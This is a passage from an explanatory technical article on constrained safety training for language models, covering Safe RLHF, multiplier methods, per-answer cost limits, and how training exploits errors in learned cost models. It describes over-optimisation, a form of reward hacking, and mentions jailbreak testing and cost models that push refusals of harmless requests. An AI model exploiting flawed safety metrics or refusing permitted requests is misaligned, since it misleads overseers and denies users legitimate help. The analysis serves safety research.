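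Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a chat model from 2023, in three rounds. From the second round on, they added prompts from *red-teaming*, in which researchers try to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent for the final model, Beaver-v3. In human comparisons, Beaver-v3's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, so raters would be expected to prefer its answers about 89 and 80 per cent of the time, respectively. These results are now dated, and the team wrote or selected the evaluation prompts itself.

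The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, with GPT-4 as the judge. None matched the adaptive multiplier. They tested no weights between 2 and 5, so a finer search might have found a better one.

### Choosing the multiplier before or during training

A small example helps to compare the later methods. For a certain prompt, the starting model gives a safe answer and a harmful one equally often. The safe answer has reward 0 and cost 0, and the harmful one has reward 2 and cost 1. Let β be the weight on the KL penalty, here 1. For a fixed λ, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^((reward − λ·cost)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The share of harmful answers is then

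1/(1 + e^(λ − 2)),

which is 88 per cent at λ = 0 and 12 per cent at λ = 4.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses this structure to avoid repeated training. The duality gap is zero over all possible policies, and the dual function has an explicit formula that involves only the starting model's answers. The developer can therefore estimate the best λ first and then train once. In the example, the estimated λ for a limit of 12 per cent is 4.

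A real network may not reach the best possible policy. If training changes the log-odds of the harmful answer only half as much as it should, the harmful share at λ = 4 is 27 per cent instead of 12. A developer who measures the trained model and keeps adjusting λ will raise it to 6, which brings the share down to 12 per cent.

Zhang and co-authors used this iterative approach in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (2025). In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), Du, Kong and Srikant describe the work as a multi-step version of the one-shot method, with an analysis of the primal–dual gap caused by policy parametrisation, a form of representation error. The guarantee assumes that this gap is bounded and that the dual function is strongly convex. It does not address errors in the learned reward and cost.

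Du and colleagues do include those errors, and their method needs less memory. It builds on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. By the formula for the best policy π, the difference in cost between two answers to the same prompt is

(1/λ) × [difference in reward − β × difference in ln(π/π₀)],

where π₀ is the starting model. A model that DPO has already trained for helpfulness supplies the reward difference. The algorithm then adjusts π until the formula predicts people's harm comparisons, estimates the new model's cost from yes-or-no safety labels, and updates λ.

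The theorem bounds the violation after K updates by a term of order 1/√K, plus errors from estimating costs and from gaps in the preference data. This bound applies to a policy drawn at random from all rounds. In the experiments, one version kept λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other started from the λ = 2 model and adapted λ for 20 training steps, using an existing Beaver cost model instead of human labels. The theorem therefore does not give a useful bound for the tested models.

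The experiments again started from Alpaca-7B and used the Safe RLHF preference data, with Beaver reward and cost models and GPT-4 as judges. On the Safe RLHF test prompts, the fixed-λ models did better than most published alternatives but worse than Beaver-v3. The adaptive version was very sensitive to its limit. Loosening the limit from 1.4 to 1.6 raised the average measured cost from −2.5 to 5.6, partly because the cost model used in training was not the one used in evaluation. The researchers' chosen limit, 1.495, gave a harmlessness score of −3.0 and a helpfulness score of −10.0. With λ fixed at 3, the scores on the same test were 10.6 and 0.1, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that adapting λ improved the model.

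*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes an "optimistic" update that stabilises training so that the final model converges. It also notes that earlier analyses assume an exact optimum over all distributions, which a large network may be unable to reach.

### Safe on average, harmful half the time

Safe RLHF originally required every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues replaced this with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce a limit on every answer. Since their costs can be negative, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this *safety compensation* in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. For example, if two answers have costs of −10 and 5, the average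 is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful.

In the earlier mean-cost example, harm could not be negative, so a low average kept serious harm rare. When costs range from −10 to 5, two-thirds of answers can have a cost of 5 and the average can still be zero, if the remaining third have a cost of −10. In one test by Peng and colleagues, the starting model already met the average limit, yet the cost model classified nearly half of its answers as unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer.

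RePO, the method of Peng and colleagues, penalises max(0, C) for each answer. At every step, it splits the batch by the sign of C. Safe answers contribute only their reward to the update, and unsafe ones contribute reward minus λ times cost. Peng and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a cost limit on every answer, provided λ can grow without bound. In the two-answer example, 0.03 per cent of answers are still harmful at λ = 10, and no finite λ eliminates them entirely. Like the constraint on the lower-level gap in a bilevel problem, a limit of zero on max(0, C) has no Slater margin.

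Peng and colleagues tested RePO on Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They report that it reduced the number of unsafe answers where a limit on the average safety cost had stopped doing so, without making the models less helpful.

### What "certifiable" covers

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the adaptive multiplier. They maximise

average reward − λ·max(0, average cost − d)

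with a fixed weight λ, which is the linear penalty on the excess from the section on penalties. Their theorem states that if rewards lie between −R and R and λ is at least R/ε, the optimal policy's average cost is at most d + ε.

The certificate therefore applies only to the exact optimum, and only to the learned cost averaged over prompts. It does not cover a model whose training stopped early, individual answers, or harm that the cost model misses. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the limit holds only in expectation. They rejected a limit on every answer because they expected it to make optimisation brittle.

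The proof also assumes that the best feasible policy has a non-negative average reward, although the theorem allows negative rewards. Suppose R = 1, the only feasible policy has reward −1, and an infeasible policy has reward 1 and an excess cost of 1.5ε. At λ = 1/ε, their penalised values are −1 and −0.5, so the infeasible policy is optimal and exceeds the limit by more than ε. Doubling the required weight to 2R/ε makes the theorem hold.

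In practice, the researchers chose λ by experiment and did not use R. If rewards ranged from −10 to 10, λ = 30 would guarantee only an excess of at most 20/30 ≈ 0.67 on a cost scale from 0 to 1, whereas an exact penalty would leave no excess. When they set λ to 30, their cost model rated every answer safe, but many answers were much less helpful.

A further guarantee covers single answers. The system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward minus λ times the excess cost. If at least one candidate is within the limit, the selected answer exceeds the limit by at most ε, with the same correction to λ. A human expert judged the selected answers for 80 prompts, with N = 10. For the model trained with the new method, CS-RLHF, 76 were safe and 73 were both safe and helpful, compared with 49 and 44 for Safe RLHF.

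### Does the penalty or the cost model matter more?

CS-RLHF also has a new cost model, which learns only from labels of "safe" or "unsafe". Pandit and colleagues trained four language models to separate the two changes, and human evaluators judged the answers:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
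| CS-RLHF | multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new penalty alone added 6 points of safety and the new cost model alone added 11, but together they added 30. The prompts came from a dataset the team had designed to expose weaknesses in the older cost model.

In human evaluations on 1,172 test prompts, CS-RLHF's win rate against Safe RLHF was 59.5 per cent for harmlessness and 54.4 per cent for helpfulness, counting ties as half. The paper's abstract gives about 60 per cent for both. Against P-SACPO, another successor of Safe RLHF, the harmlessness win rate was only 51.3 per cent, and 948 of the 1,172 comparisons were ties.

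Dai and colleagues had found the opposite about cost models. Training improved harmlessness much less when they used a safety classifier's raw scores as the cost than when they combined rankings and labels. Pandit and colleagues argue that rankings can push a safe answer's cost above zero, which marks it as unsafe, because the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of labels. In their example, a very safe answer has a cost of −0.9, and annotators consistently rank a second safe answer as slightly more harmful. With about twice as many comparisons as labels, the second answer's best-fitting cost is 0.1.

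That ratio does not match the loss that Dai and colleagues published. In their loss, every comparison comes with labels for both answers, so the number of labels grows with the number of comparisons. With equal numbers, the second answer in the example has a cost of −0.45, which makes it safe.

The measured errors are more serious than those in this example. On 1,000 labelled answers, Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Their own model, trained on the same data, flagged 22 safe answers and missed 8 unsafe ones. The Safe RLHF model therefore classified 58 per cent of the answers correctly, whereas Dai and colleagues had reported about 86 per cent for it. The two teams may have used different versions of the model or different cut-offs. If the lower figure is right, training a policy against this cost model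 strongly favours refusing harmless requests.

### Choosing data so that fine-tuning stays safe

A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data can also improve safety by choosing which examples to use. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats this choice as a bilevel problem. Each example has an adjustable rank that determines its weight in training. The lower level fine-tunes the model on the weighted examples, and the upper level adjusts the ranks so that the fine-tuned model has a low loss on a set of safe answers.

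SEAL replaces the lower level with a penalty, as in the value-function approach:

minimise (1 − γ) × safe loss + γ × (weighted fine-tuning loss − its lowest value).

At γ = 0.9, the lower-level gap has nine times the weight of the safe loss. The algorithm can raise γ during training, but γ never reaches 1, so some gap can remain.

Like V-PBGD, the algorithm trains two copies of the model. Both learn from the fine-tuning data, and the first also learns from the safe answers. If an example has a higher loss in the first copy than in the second, it probably conflicts with the safe answers, and its rank falls. For example, a guide to stealing passwords might have a loss of 3 in the first copy and 1 in the second, so its rank would fall. A difficult maths problem might have a loss of 2 in both copies, so its rank would not change.

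A version that needs less computation drops the second copy, on the assumption that a large model can fit every example almost perfectly. The maths problem then also moves down until the model learns to solve it, so this version may remove hard but harmless data.

After ranking, the developer keeps a chosen percentage of the examples and fine-tunes on them as usual. The bilevel problem optimises smooth weights, but the final run uses a cut-off and sometimes a larger model, so even an exact solution would not guarantee the safest final model. Compared with random selection, SEAL increased win rates by 8.5 per cent on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 9.7 per cent on Merlinite-7B, both now old models. A win rate compares two models' answers, so it does not measure how many answers remain harmful.

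Fine-tuning can reduce safety even when the data look harmless. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) called such trade-offs between safety and performance poorly understood. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses two common strategies for safe fine-tuning and relates the trade-off to the similarity of the data, the overlap between contexts and the shape of the alignment loss.

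The more sharply the alignment loss curves, the less a model can improve at a new skill before the loss exceeds its limit. Suppose that moving the parameters a distance z improves the skill by z and raises the alignment loss by κz²/2. If the developer permits a rise of 0.02, z can be at most 0.2 when κ = 1 and 0.02 when κ = 100. In both cases, doubling the improvement quadruples the rise in alignment loss. Overlap between the training data and dangerous requests also matters. A flexible model can learn new answers to cooking questions without changing its answers to dangerous requests, but not if the training data contain prompts that resemble those requests.

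Recent tests show that the trade-off also depends on the model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) evaluated SafeLoRA, a variant of a low-compute fine-tuning method, designed to preserve safety. On two Llama models, SafeLoRA made answers safer but the models less capable for all four datasets. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on science questions, it reduced both safety and accuracy. The paper also marks models whose answers to safety questions had become incoherent, since such a model can have a low harm rate without being useful.

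### How cost-model error grows during training

Developers usually test a cost model on answers from existing models, but training then changes which answers the language model gives. Let c be the true harm of an answer and ĉ its learned cost. Suppose the absolute error |c − ĉ| averages e over the starting model's answers and is never more than B. The error after training has a bound in terms of the KL divergence from the starting model:

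1. The true average harm of the trained model differs from its learned average cost by at most its average absolute error.
2. The absolute error lies between 0 and B. Its average can therefore rise by at most B times the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of answers.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most √(KL/2).

Hence

error in expected cost ≤ e + B√(KL/2).

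With e = 0.02, B = 1 and KL = 0.5, the bound is 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52. A cost model that was off by 2 percentage points on average before training could be off by up to 52 afterwards. If the learned harm rate is 1 per cent, the true rate could be as high as 53 per cent.

Pinsker's inequality overstates the danger here. The worst case is a cost model that is completely wrong about 2 per cent of the starting model's answers and right about the rest. Raising the share of those answers from 2 per cent to q requires a divergence of at least q ln(q/0.02) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.98). Solving for q gives the exact maximum:

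| KL divergence | Bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 2 | no information | 0.67 |
| 4 | no information | 1 |

The divergence covers whole answers, so it adds up over their tokens. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over a 200-token answer. The costs in Safe RLHF also have no fixed maximum, so the bound B may be infinite unless the developer converts them to probabilities.

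The same bound depends only on the system's answers, so it also applies if the developer changes how the system selects words and leaves the weights alone, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) proposes.

### Why training finds the errors

Random changes to a model would rarely come near this worst case, but optimisation can. In the two-answer example, suppose the cost model misses one in 25 harmful answers. The starting model gives 50 per cent safe answers, 48 per cent harmful answers that the cost model detects and 2 per cent harmful answers that it misses. Both kinds of harmful answer have reward 2, but the missed ones have a learned cost of 0.

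At λ = 4, the best policy gives 70 per cent safe answers, 9 per cent caught and 21 per cent missed. The learned harm rate is therefore 9 per cent, while the true rate is 30 per cent. Raising λ to 10 almost eliminates the caught answers, but the missed ones rise to 23 per cent. A stricter limit therefore reduces the learned harm rate by a much larger proportion than the true rate.

Selecting the best of N answers has a similar effect. If 2 per cent of answers are harmful but missed by the cost model, and these answers have the highest rewards, a single draw returns one 2 per cent of the time. Selecting the best of ten returns one 18 per cent of the time, because it picks such an answer whenever the ten include one. Pandit and colleagues prove a bound for best-of-N selection that gets worse as N grows when the reward and cost models contain errors. To make selection more robust to these errors,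 they suggest choosing randomly among the candidates, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such *over-optimisation* for reward models in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised language models to score well on the smaller ones. The scores given by the large model rose and then fell, while those given by the smaller models kept rising.

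There is less evidence about cost models. Pandit and colleagues had experts check answers that the CS-RLHF cost model rated safe. Of the answers from the language model trained against that cost model, 56 of 898 (6.2 per cent) were unsafe, compared with 72 of 786 (9.2 per cent) from Safe RLHF, which was trained against a different cost model. Strong over-optimisation should have made the first rate higher than the second, so this test shows no sign of it. But the two language models also differ in overall safety, and longer training could change the result.

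### Replies to over-optimisation

One remedy is to limit how far training can optimise the learned scores. In the example, doubling β to 2 and raising λ to 8 reduces missed answers from 21 to 9 per cent and the true harm rate from 30 to 14 per cent. Capping the reward at 1 while keeping β = 1 and λ = 4 has the same effect. Both changes reduce the gain from giving a missed harmful answer, but they can also limit legitimate improvements in helpfulness.

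A developer can also train several cost models and use the highest of their scores. If a second model independently misses one in 25 harmful answers, the harmful answers that both miss make up only 0.08 per cent of the starting model's answers. The missed share after training at λ = 4 is then 1 per cent instead of 21. But two cost models trained on the same labels may miss the same answers, in which case the second doesn't help.

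Labelling new answers after training gives the next cost model more examples of the errors that training exploited. In the example, 100 labelled answers would include about two that the cost model missed before training and about 21 afterwards. Dai and colleagues collected new answers and labels in each of the three rounds of Safe RLHF. Their cost model's classification accuracy was 95.6 per cent in the first round, 84.5 in the second and 85.9 in the third. The fall shows that accuracy on one round's answers is a poor guide to accuracy on the next, but it does not measure over-optimisation, because the test data changed between rounds and red-teaming made the prompts harder.

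Fresh human judgements matter for evaluation too. Du and colleagues used one Beaver cost model to train with their adaptive method and another to evaluate the results, both from the Safe RLHF project. A kind of harm that neither model detects would not appear in the results. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also takes its safety cost from a Beaver model, in an experiment on Pythia-70m, which has only 70 million parameters.

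Comparisons with recent commercial models are rare. Pandit and colleagues tested CS-RLHF and GPT-5 on 40 new jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around a model's safeguards). They report that 15 per cent of CS-RLHF's answers were unsafe and that it gave twice as many safe answers as GPT-5. They count any information that could help an offender as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, so a model that answers legitimate questions about dangerous subjects will do badly.
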